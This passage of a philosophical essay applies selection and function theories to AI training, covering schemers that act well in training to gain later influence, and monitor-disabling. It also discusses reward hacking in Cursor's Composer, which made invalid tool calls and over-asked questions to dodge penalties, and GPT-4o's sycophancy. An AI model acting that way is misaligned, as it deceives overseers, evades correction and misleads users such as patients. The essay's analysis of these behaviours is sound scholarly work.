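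The agents in this game can affect only themselves. Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article increased a user type's interest in similar articles, and users became more or less likely to return depending on how much the top article interested them. Twenty recommenders learned to predict clicks, and an outer loop copied the most accurate recommenders every ten steps.

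Over 20 runs, the outer loop raised accuracy sooner than ordinary training, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. At the same level of accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60% and less when accuracy was below that. Context swapping did not help. The simulated users changed because of rules written into the simulation, so the experiment cannot be used to estimate how much real services change people. But it shows how an outer loop that measures only accuracy can select recommenders partly for making users more predictable.

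Human decisions can form an outer loop too. Carlsmith mentions researchers who try several learning algorithms and keep the ones that work best. He expects the resulting pressure towards long-term goals to be weak compared with gradient descent.

### Acting well now to gain influence later

Carlsmith is mainly concerned about "schemers", models that seek high reward in training so that they, or other AI systems, will have more power later. He illustrates this with an example from Hubinger and colleagues (2019). A robot wants to go to location B, but its developers are training it to go to location A and will change its weights if it doesn't. The robot goes to A in both training episodes, then to B in the three episodes after training, when its weights no longer change.

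The robot's motive is about B, but arriving at A earned the reward that reinforced its disposition. The visits to B came after the last update, so they fail the causal test. Similarly, a medical student may study hard because she wants to be rich, but the examiners pass her because of her answers, not her later wealth.

Part of the robot's plan does succeed during training. If what Carlsmith calls the goal-guarding hypothesis is right, a model that earns high reward protects its goals from modification, so going to A helps the robot's goal survive. But the goal's survival can't explain why training retained it, because surviving training is the same thing as being retained. Similarly, saying that zebras' stripes were selected for being inherited would explain nothing, since they were selected because they kept flies away. The robot's goal survives because it leads the robot to A, and going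 to A earns reward.

Some AI safety researchers apply the same distinction more generally in what they call the behavioural selection model. They start from cognitive patterns, the processes inside a model that produce its actions. They then ask which patterns would, by acting as they do in training, cause themselves to have influence in deployment. Several kinds could do equally well:

- A fitness-seeker aims at having that influence, or at something that leads to it, such as reward.
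- A schemer wants the influence as a means to some long-term goal.
- A kludge is a collection of narrower aims that served well in training, such as passing particular tests and telling users what they want to hear.

Suppose the surest way to earn reward in a coding task is to exploit a faulty test. All three patterns would exploit it, so the rewards could not favour one over another. In deployment, a kludge might keep writing code that passes particular tests but be poor at finding new ways to cheat. A capable reward-seeker might interfere with whatever calculates its score. A schemer might disable the systems that monitor it, or try to influence how developers train its successors. We could know exactly which effect earned the reward and still not know which of these behaviours to expect, just as we could not tell from the training history in CoinRun that the agent would run past the coin.

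The behavioural selection model leaves out processes that may matter more than selection. A system may reflect on its aims and revise them, and this could be the main source of its motives. Carlsmith describes how training might produce a tangle of habits and impulses that a model later organises into one long-term goal. Culture explains many human motives that selection among our ancestors does not. AI systems with lasting memories that exchange messages and keep learning may likewise acquire new motives during deployment.

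Some of these later changes could involve selection. If many copies of a system write notes, and later copies keep the notes that led to success, effects in deployment influence which dispositions last, even though the weights stay fixed. But if one deployed system thinks about its notes and adopts a new aim, that isn't selection, because no process has compared alternatives by their effects.

Evidence that a model acts differently in training and deployment is not enough to identify its motive. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who leads research on a coding model at the AI code-editor company Cursor, says that models can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one. He describes models trying tricks to raise their reward when they recognise a simulation. A schemer might do this, but so might a reward-seeker, or a model in which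 training had merely linked certain tricks to features of the simulator.

### Ratings from ChatGPT's users

Effects that occur only in deployment can more easily influence which behaviours are selected when developers use people's reactions in further training. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Three days later, the company began restoring the previous version.

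According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company combines several reward signals in reinforcement learning, and its April update added one based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes users' ratings probably added to the shift towards sycophancy, because they sometimes favour agreeable responses.

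If so, agreeing with users in deployment pleased them enough to affect their ratings, and this effect helped make a later version more agreeable. The effect passes the causal test, though how much it contributed is uncertain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that changes to memory and the use of fresher data may also have contributed. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

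A simple calculation shows how changes that are harmless separately can favour sycophancy together. Suppose that agreeing with a mistake earns 0.5 more than correcting it on users' ratings and 0.2 less on the main signal. If users' ratings have weight w and the main signal has the rest, the net advantage of agreeing is

0.5w − 0.2(1 − w)

This is positive when w is above about 0.29. Suppose w starts at 0.20 and two changes to the training each raise it by 0.07. Either change alone raises w to only 0.27, so training still discourages agreement, but both together raise it to 0.34, so training encourages agreement.

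OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. A person can rate a response within seconds of reading it, so the rating will not show whether months of flattery leave that person less able to make decisions. In Carlsmith's terms, such an effect lies beyond the incentivised episode. OpenAI said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight, which would extend the episode if the later measurements change the training updates.

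OpenAI also had to choose between whole models. In an A/B test, it gave the updated model to a small number of users and compared their responses with those of users who had a different version. The users with the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the formal tests before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive reactions, then withdrew it within days. The withdrawal went against both the users' ratings, which had probably favoured agreeable responses, and the A/B test, which had favoured the agreeable model.

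### Training on live use

Cursor connects deployment to training much more directly. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how Cursor trains Tab, a model that suggests the next change as a programmer types. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Programmers can accept or ignore each suggestion, and Cursor uses their responses to adjust the model's weights with a policy-gradient method.

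In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer will accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

So a suggestion with a 30% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of +0.05, while one with a 20% chance has an expected reward of −0.05. Training should lead the model to make suggestions only when their chance of acceptance is above 25%.

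Policy gradients need responses from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version before it can calculate the next update. Jain reports that each round took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, programmers would therefore have accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and dismissed far fewer.

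Real programmers accept suggestions only in deployment, yet training here plainly selects for their acceptance. It does not select for everything that follows from acceptance. If a suggestion introduces a fault that appears a month later, the reward for its acceptance has already changed the weights.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a similar process for Composer, a Cursor model that carries out longer programming tasks. A computer is fairly easy to simulate, but the person directing the work is hard to simulate, so Cursor trained the model on real users' responses. It could release a new version about every five hours. In A/B tests, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

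Live training can also select for effects that the developers did not intend. Cursor's model Composer often calls tools, for instance to read files. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so these examples never received a negative reward. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. On such tasks, training would make most other responses less likely without penalising invalid calls, so invalid calls could gain some of the lost probability. The relevant effect of an invalid call was to remove the example from the training data. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

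In another case, Composer avoided risky edits by asking the user questions, because it could not be penalised for code it had not written. Without correction, the editing rate would have fallen steeply. The developers noticed the decline through their monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" how to escape negative rewards. That may fairly describe its motive, but the rewards would favour broken calls whether or not anything in the model represented the scoring rule. Here too, why the behaviour spread is a separate question from what aim, if any, was behind it.

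They also argue that reward hacking is less likely to go unchallenged in live training, because real users want their work done and object when a model cheats. This is true of failures that users can see and that affect the reward. But Cursor found the excess of questions by monitoring the editing rate, and users who tried OpenAI's sycophantic update in the A/B test seemed to like it.

### Choosing among models and products

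A version of Composer that has earned high rewards may still never reach users again. Before releasing it, Cursor runs a set of tests to check that it has not become significantly worse. Based on these tests, Cursor can reject a change that live users' responses had favoured.

Developers' own preferences can also determine which model is selected. According to AI Engineer, users praised early prototypes of Cursor's coding model for their speed but did not find them capable enough for everyday work. Cursor then looked for a checkpoint, a saved version of the model, that its own developers would choose to use every day. Cursor was selecting among whole models for their effects on its developers' work.

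The various processes differ in what competes and where:

| Process | Variants | Shared environment | What it retains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's reinforcement learning | Responses to a prompt | The prompts and the combined reward signals | Dispositions in the model's weights |
| OpenAI's A/B test | The updated and the existing model | A small number of ChatGPT users | The updated model, until its withdrawal |
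| Live training of Tab | Different suggestions, or none | The situations in which Tab's users write code | Dispositions in the next version |
| Live training of Composer | Different ways of handling a task | Tasks and reactions of Composer's users | Dispositions in the next version |
| Cursor's tests before release | The new and the previous version of Composer | A fixed set of test tasks | The version that Cursor releases |
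| Choice by Cursor's developers | Checkpoints | The developers' daily work | The checkpoint they are willing to use |
| Choice by customers | Competing products | The market, if all products are open to the same customers | The products that stay in use |

An A/B test that assigns people at random resembles a common garden experiment. The comparison is less clean when customers choose a product for themselves. A coding product's users may finish more projects because they happen to be more skilled than its rivals' users, even if the model is no better. But if the model's abilities attracted those skilled customers, its advantage is more like habitat choice and can count as selection.

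Developers' choice of a finished model cannot explain how that model acquired its dispositions. It can affect later models, however, if developers train those models from the chosen one or reuse its training methods.

Selection among products may work against selection within each product. Suppose two companies have equal shares of the market. One company's assistant agrees with 60% of users' mistaken opinions and the other's with 20%, so the average across all users is 40%. Both companies then train their assistants to agree less, and the rates fall to 55% and 15%. Meanwhile, customers move to the more agreeable assistant until it has 80% of the market. The average rises to 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 15, or 47%, even though each assistant agrees less than before.

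The Price equation divides this change into two parts. Customers' choices contribute +12 percentage points, because the average would have risen to 52% if neither assistant had changed. Retraining contributes −5 points. Agreement was therefore selected against among responses within each company's training, but selected for among products in the market. Krueger and colleagues' agents had the same kind of conflict, since the inner algorithm favoured defecting while the outer loop could favour cooperating.

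### Which users' reactions count

Training rarely uses feedback from every deployment environment at once. Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor is exploring ways to adapt Composer to particular organisations by training on their interactions. Suppose Cursor trains a version on the reactions of programmers at a bank, who like small, cautious edits, and a games studio then starts using the same version. Its caution was selected for its effects at the bank. The studio's reactions played no part, even if its programmers like cautious edits just as much. If Cursor later trains on the studio's reactions too, they can help explain later versions' dispositions. Selection in the two places will then combine, much as in compound selection.

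A company that collects ratings from all its users may still train its assistant mainly on ratings from one group. Suppose the assistant has equal numbers of conversations with pupils and with patients, but one pupil in ten rates the answer and only one patient in a thousand does. Pupils then supply about 99% of the ratings. If the company gives each rating equal weight in training, the assistant's effects on patients will have hardly any influence on the next version.

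## Does a behaviour keep its function when the environment changes?

Suppose a company sells the agreeing assistant to a medical service, collects no ratings from patients, never changes the weights again and trains no successor. Agreeing won the raters' approval in training, and we can grant that training selected it for this effect. A patient writes that his chest pain is only indigestion, and the assistant agrees. No rater sees the answer. The patient feels relieved and puts off seeing a doctor, although the service bought the assistant to give sound advice.

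Two philosophers could accept all these facts and still disagree about what agreeing is for in the medical service, because they define functions differently.

### Missing conditions

On Millikan's account, agreeing keeps the function it acquired in training. An item's proper function depends on what earlier items of its kind did, and its present surroundings affect only whether it can perform that function. In *A Bet With Peacocke*, Millikan (2021) gives the example of sperm tails, most of which never push a sperm into an egg because most sperm never get near one. Pushing sperm into eggs is still their function, because the tails that succeeded are the reason such tails exist today.

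Millikan calls the circumstances that explain past successes Normal conditions, with a capital letter because they need not be usual. Worker bees, for example, find nectar by following another bee's dance. The dance works only if there is nectar at the place it indicates, the weather is mild, and no bee-eater is waiting on the way. If the bees meet a bee-eater, the dance fails although nothing is wrong with it.

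The same is true of an unplugged desk lamp, whereas a lamp with a broken wire is defective. The assistant in the medical service is like the unplugged lamp, because it still has the disposition that training gave it but there is no rater to approve its answers. If damage to the weights made it answer in gibberish, that would be a malfunction.

A behaviour can also lead to a good result without performing its function. Millikan imagines bees that follow a mistaken dance and find nectar only because a strong wind blows them off course, so the dance has not worked properly. Similarly, if the patient really does have indigestion, the assistant's agreement may save him a pointless trip to hospital, but that alone does not mean the agreement has performed its function.

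The assistant may never have seen a medical message in training, but this makes no difference, because a proper function can be relational, like that of the chameleon's colour-matching cells. Millikan's example is callouses, which protect a violinist's fingertips and a clarinettist's thumb but have the single function of protecting whatever skin is beneath them. Similarly, agreeing could have the function of winning approval from whoever scores the answer, whatever the answer is about.

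We could instead describe the function as winning approval from whoever *reads* the answer. Agreeing would then perform its function every day in the medical service, by winning the approval of relieved patients. Both descriptions fit training, where the same people read and scored the answers. But Millikan looks for the explanation that covers past successes, and this favours the first description, because a reader's approval strengthened the disposition only by reaching the training algorithm as a score.

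The main objection is that a behaviour can keep such a function even when it no longer has any chance of performing it. No answer in the medical service will ever reach a rater, whereas some sperm in every generation still reach an egg.

### How recent must the selection be?

Flightless birds raise the same problem. Penguins' flippers and emus' wings descend from forelimbs that natural selection favoured for flight, but flight is no longer their function, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Godfrey-Smith and Paul Griffiths therefore proposed "modern history" theories in the 1990s, on which only recent selection determines a trait's function. In Godfrey-Smith's 1994 version, a trait's functions are the effects that explain why natural selection has recently maintained it.

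Griffiths also suggested a test for what counts as recent, which García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023) describe in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*. The period must be long enough that the trait would have degenerated somewhat if it had contributed nothing to fitness. For example, unused wings tend to shrink over many generations, so a wing that has stayed strong for that long has probably been useful.

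Because its weights are fixed, the assistant agrees with patients as often after ten years of deployment as it did at the end of training, even if agreeing does no good. No period of deployment is therefore long enough to pass Griffiths's test, which requires enough time for a trait to degenerate without selection, so training remains the last period that counts as recent. By this test, agreeing keeps the function of winning approval for as long as the weights exist. One could instead measure recency by the calendar, but any cut-off, such as two years, would be arbitrary.

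The result may differ if training continued after the rewards for agreement ended. Suppose the company finished with 5,000 steps of training on programming tasks, and an unrewarded disposition becomes 10% less frequent every 1,000 steps. An assistant that had agreed with 80% of mistaken opinions would then agree with about 47%. Because the disposition had time to decline, the earlier rewards would no longer count as recent, and agreeing would have lost its function before the medical service bought the assistant.

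According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Neander and Alex Rosenberg handle such cases by dividing a trait's line of descent at the points where selection for an effect starts or stops. A trait has the function only if there was selection for that effect within its own segment. The weights that resulted from the programming tasks clearly belong to a new segment. It is less clear which segment contains weights whose last update rewarded agreement, because selection for agreement stopped at the same moment the weights stopped changing.

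Copying the weights does not make the selection any more recent. The medical service may run a thousand copies of the assistant, and since Millikan counts copies of copies as reproductions, each can inherit the function. Computers also check copied files and discard damaged ones, much as natural selection can maintain a trait that every animal already has by removing harmful mutations. But the check rejects any altered file, including one that would have given better advice, so it preserves the disposition to agree regardless of what agreeing does.

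Selection needs variation, and perfect copies don't vary. In 1999 Schwartz proposed an addition to the modern history theory: during a period without variation, a trait keeps its function only if it is still useful. This condition plausibly applies to the trait in general rather than to each individual. A zoo zebra's stripes would keep their function as long as stripes still deterred flies in the wild. The assistant is more like a species that survives only in zoos. No copy of it can still win a rater's approval by agreeing, so on Schwartz's condition agreeing has lost its function.

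A trait keeps its function only if it remains useful through the effect for which it was selected. Penguins' flippers are useful for swimming, but this does not preserve the function of flight. Similarly, agreeing with patients does not keep its original function just because patients like it and the service therefore keeps the assistant. Applying this condition to models also requires a new definition of "useful", because a trait is useful to an animal when it helps the animal survive or reproduce, and a model does neither in the ordinary sense.

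### Useful for something else

In 1982 the palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced the term exaptation for a feature with a use that selection did not originally shape it for. García-Valdecasas and Deacon give the example of feathers, which first kept dinosaurs warm and only later became useful for flying. Ostriches have likewise come to use their wings for balance and display. Gould and Vrba reserved "function" for what selection had shaped a feature to do, and called the useful results of an exaptation its "effects".

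Agreement might be an exaptation in the medical service. A frightened patient who feels that the assistant believes her may mention a symptom she would otherwise have kept to herself, and a doctor may then discover a serious illness. Agreeing is useful here, but training did not select it for calming patients. The delay in treating the man with chest pain is not an exaptation, because it benefits nobody.

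It is harder to say whose benefit matters. Biologists ask whether a feature helps the organism that has it, but the assistant's agreement may benefit a patient, the medical service or the company that sells the model. Agreement that pleases a patient today may also harm him next week. Calling agreement an exaptation is therefore incomplete unless we say who benefits.

Selection can later act on an exaptation in its new role. García-Valdecasas and Deacon say the trait will then tend to show signs of fine-tuning, as feathers did when their structure changed in ways that helped flight. If the company started training the assistant on how calm patients were, the assistant might learn to agree more with frightened patients and less with others. In our case the weights are fixed, so the assistant cannot change this way, and calming patients remains a lucky effect.

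### Which habitat does a deployed model have?

Bigelow and Pargetter (1987), in *Functions*, object to defining functions by the past at all. They argue that if having a function means having helped ancestors to survive, a trait's function cannot explain why the trait survived. Biologists avoided a similar problem by treating fitness as a propensity, as Brandon does. Otherwise the fittest would by definition be the animals that survived, and "the survival of the fittest" would be an empty phrase.

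Bigelow and Pargetter likewise hold that a trait has a function when it gives a creature a propensity that improves its chances of survival in its natural habitat. The trait can have a function even if it never produces its effect. Most bees never use their stings, just as many fragile glasses never break. A useful new trait also has a function as soon as it appears, before selection has acted on it. For artefacts, they replace the propensity to survive with a propensity to be selected by people, based on what people want at the time of selection rather than what the original maker planned.

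To apply this to the assistant, we have to decide what its natural habitat is. Bigelow and Pargetter say that when an animal's surroundings suddenly change, we at first keep treating the old surroundings as its natural habitat and later switch to the new ones, and that the point of the switch is vague. They add that the term is ambiguous for domestic animals. An assistant's natural habitat is even harder to identify, because the assistant will never return to the raters who shaped it, and copies of it may be deployed in a hospital, a school and a software company on the same day.

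If the assistant's natural habitat is the training environment, agreeing has the function of winning raters' approval. If its habitat is the medical service, the function depends on what keeps the assistant in use. Suppose medical services renew 80% of their contracts for the agreeing assistant and would renew 70% for a blunter one, because patients prefer agreement. Agreeing then has the function of pleasing patients. A year later, the services begin to count missed heart attacks, and renewals for the agreeing assistant fall to 40%. Agreeing no longer has that function, even though the assistant's weights and the patients' preferences are the same.

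Bigelow and Pargetter discuss an awkward case for their theory. Doctors use the sound of the heartbeat to diagnose diseases, so the sound now helps people survive, but it seems wrong to say its function is to alert doctors. They reply that the sound is an unavoidable by-product of pumping and would be there whether or not doctors listened. They suggest that a more careful version of the theory might exclude such automatic contributions.

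Excluding them could change the conclusion about the assistant. If it agrees with patients only because training on other subjects made it agree about everything, its agreement in medicine is also a by-product. That agreement would then have no function in medicine, even while it was bringing in contracts.

A further difficulty is Millikan's argument that we cannot identify normal conditions without looking at the past. She argues that they cannot simply be the average conditions for mice. If someone threw every mouse except Amos into outer space, the average conditions would be those of outer space, where Amos's main disposition would be to explode. Nor can they be the best conditions for mice, because those include a world without cats. Millikan concludes that we need at least the conditions in which mice's dispositions helped them in the past. If she is right, a theory that was meant to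 be forward-looking still depends on history when it appeals to a natural habitat.

### Contributions to a larger system

On Robert Cummins's 1975 account, the function of a part is its contribution to some capacity of a larger system that we want to explain, so the account does not need a natural habitat. Clouds, for instance, have the function of producing rain in the water cycle. Millikan accepts this as a legitimate use of the word, but she points out that clouds, unlike hearts, have no purpose.

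Agreeing has many functions in Cummins's sense, depending on what we want to explain. It has the function of pleasing patients if we want to explain how the medical service keeps them, and of delaying treatment if we want to explain why a hospital sees so many heart attacks too late. We can find these functions without knowing anything about training, and someone who wants to prevent the delays may learn more from them than from the assistant's history.

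The usual objection to Cummins's account is that it does not allow for malfunction. On his account, a part must be able to do whatever its function is, but a can opener that cannot open any can still has the function of opening cans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions two replies. Some philosophers say that biology does not need a notion of malfunction, and others treat abnormal functioning as statistically unusual functioning. The second reply oddly implies that if the assistant agrees with 90% of patients' mistaken opinions, it functions abnormally whenever it corrects one.

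### Outcomes that survive a change of conditions

Nicholas Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), requires both a suitable origin and an ability to cope with different circumstances. An outcome is what he calls a task function of a system if it meets two conditions:

- **Robustness.** The system produces the outcome in response to a range of inputs and in a range of relevant external conditions.
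- **Stabilisation or design.** Natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to the system's own persistence has stabilised the system's production of the outcome, or someone designed the system to produce it.

A person can pick up a cup from anywhere on a table, even if there is a bottle in the way. A simple machine that always makes the same movement gets the cup only when somebody has put it in exactly the right place. The machine's makers may have kept that movement because it worked, but the machine does not get the cup robustly.

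The CoinRun agent is an intermediate case, because the reward stabilised getting the coin across many layouts, but only with the coin in its usual place. Getting the coin is therefore a task function if the relevant conditions are those of training, but not if they include other coin positions. Someone who looked only at the history of rewards would not notice this difference.

The assistant's case is similar. In training, it won approval robustly across messages and raters, and feedback stabilised this behaviour. If the relevant conditions are those of training, winning approval is still its task function, even though the assistant cannot do it in the medical service. If robustness has to hold in the service, winning approval is no longer its task function. In both settings, the assistant robustly affirms the opinion in the message, a behaviour that feedback stabilised as a means to approval.

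Even a behaviour that people designed must be robust to be a task function. The company may have designed the assistant to give sound advice, which would satisfy the second condition. But if the advice is sound only when the patient is already right, the assistant does not give sound advice robustly, so giving it is not a task function.

It is hard to say how wide the range of conditions must be and which conditions are relevant. If the requirement is too strict, hardly any system will have task functions. If it is too weak, an outcome may qualify even though it depends on a coincidence, such as the coin always being next to the wall.

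### Functions from present use

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes to leave training history out of the account of what makes a model's internal state represent one thing rather than another. It replaces etiological functions, which depend on a thing's causal history, with "deployment functions". An AI system has a deployment function to do something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. A chatbot that people deploy to answer factual questions has this function even if it learned only to predict the next word.

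A part of the system has the function of doing F if it contributes to the system's deployment function by doing F. Hurshman argued in 2024 that the parts of opaque neural networks cannot get functions from people's intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how those parts work. The paper answers with the example of ancient Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because some of its minerals form plates that resist fracture. The Romans could not have conceived of these plates, but the paper holds that forming them was the minerals' function, because the plates helped the concrete do what the Romans wanted it for.

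According to the paper, a theory of functions meant to explain what AI systems represent should allow parts to malfunction, allow internal states to misrepresent things, and suit the aims of interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models. These researchers mostly want to predict failures and explain how a model performs the tasks people use it for now. The paper grants that etiological functions meet the first two requirements but argues that they fail the third, because training may have stabilised roles that differ from a model's present use.

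In the medical service, the assistant's deployment function is to give sound advice. If we extend the account from internal parts to dispositions, agreeing with the patient contributes to this function when he is right and interferes with it when he is wrong. The disposition to agree exists because agreeing pleased people, but pleasing people is not one of its functions here. It might become one if another company offered the same weights as a companion for lonely people.

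A defender of historical accounts will reply that only history explains why the assistant has this disposition. The service's wish for sound advice did not make it agreeable, and a developer who wants to avoid the same fault in the next model needs to know what the raters rewarded. That is a good reason to keep the historical notion of function, but it does not answer the paper's third point. A nurse deciding whether to trust the assistant needs to know how well it advises patients, and the reason it became agreeable is at most a clue to that.

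The example of concrete does not decide between the two sides. If Roman builders kept the recipe because harbours built with it lasted, forming plates was also a selected effect of the minerals. Bigelow and Pargetter described toolmakers who copy a tool's shape because it works, without realising that the shape gives the tool its balance. A historical account can explain the shape's function in that case too. The two sides disagree only about the first batch of concrete, whose minerals had a deployment function but no record of success.

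Deployment functions also make it hard to account for malfunction. A part gets its function by contributing to the system's purpose, so a part that has never contributed anything seems to have no function that it could fail to perform. We can identify a faulty can opener's function by looking at other can openers, but an internal part of a neural network may have no counterparts elsewhere, so we would have to rely on occasions when the same part worked.

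### Selection as a filter

García-Valdecasas and Deacon criticise all selected-effects theories. One of their objections is that a theory giving every inherited trait a function would give one to the red colour of heart muscle. They aim this objection only at versions that do not emphasise selection *for* a trait, so it does not affect accounts that use Sober's distinction.

Two other objections apply to every version of the theory. The first is that selection only filters traits passively, while the animals do the physical work of staying alive and reproducing. The second is that the theory leads to an infinite regress, because an effect counts as functional only in relation to earlier selected effects, which depend on still earlier ones. García-Valdecasas and Deacon would instead define a function by the work an organism does at each moment to resist decay. A mammal, for example, uses energy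 to replace the heat it loses through its skin.

Defenders of selected effects can stop the regress. The first hearts that pumped blood helped their owners survive before pumping blood was their function. Likewise, an agreeing response could earn a reward before agreeing had any function in the assistant.

The point about physical work is stronger, because selection explains why a disposition is present but not how it produces its effects. To explain why the patient stays at home, we need to know what the model computes and how he reacts to its answer. However, under the alternative definition, the assistant's agreement would have no function even in training, because people do all the work of keeping a language model running, such as supplying the electricity and repairing the computers.

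### When functions conflict

Even a single theory can give one trait two conflicting functions, and Garson accepts that his generalised theory does this. On his view of addiction, the brain's reward system can acquire the function of pursuing a drug at the expense of the food and sex it evolved to pursue.

Harriet Fagerberg objected in 2022 that a theory of function should not produce conflicting norms. Garson replied that the conflicts are an interesting result, and that the traditional theory produces them too, because selection can act at several levels. Among water striders, which are pond insects, for example, selection between individuals may favour sexually aggressive males while selection between groups works against them.

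Training could produce such a conflict in the assistant. Suppose ordinary raters first reward agreement because they like it. Later, doctors reward the assistant for agreeing with patients who have correctly identified their illness, because this confirms a true diagnosis. Agreeing would then have been selected both for pleasing people and for confirming true diagnoses. When a patient is wrong, agreeing can still please them, but it can't confirm a true diagnosis. If agreeing also has the derived function of giving sound answers, it fails at that too.

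We can accept these conflicts without concluding that the assistant both ought and ought not to agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that defenders of historical theories of mental content treat the norms that come with functions as descriptive. We can't infer what an assistant should do from the claim that the function of agreeing is to win approval unless we add a premise about what matters, such as the patient's health.

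The table shows how the accounts apply to the original case, in which the medical service uses fixed weights and collects no ratings.

| Account | Function of agreeing in the medical service | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | Winning approval, though this is impossible there | The function may remain idle for ever |
| Modern history | Winning approval, if training rewarded agreement until the end | Fixed weights never degenerate, so the function never lapses |
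| Continuing usefulness | None, since agreeing can no longer win raters' approval | "Useful" has no obvious meaning for a model |
| Exaptation | None, though calming patients may be a useful effect | We must decide whose benefit counts |
| Forward-looking propensity | Pleasing patients, if the service is the natural habitat and this keeps the assistant in use | The natural habitat is unclear |
| Causal role | Whatever it contributes to the system we are analysing | A part that cannot do its job has no function |
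| Task function | Winning approval, if the conditions of training are the relevant ones | The required range of conditions is vague |
| Deployment function | Supporting sound advice when the patient is right, and none when he is wrong | It does not explain why the disposition exists |
| Work against decay | None | It excludes systems that do not maintain themselves |
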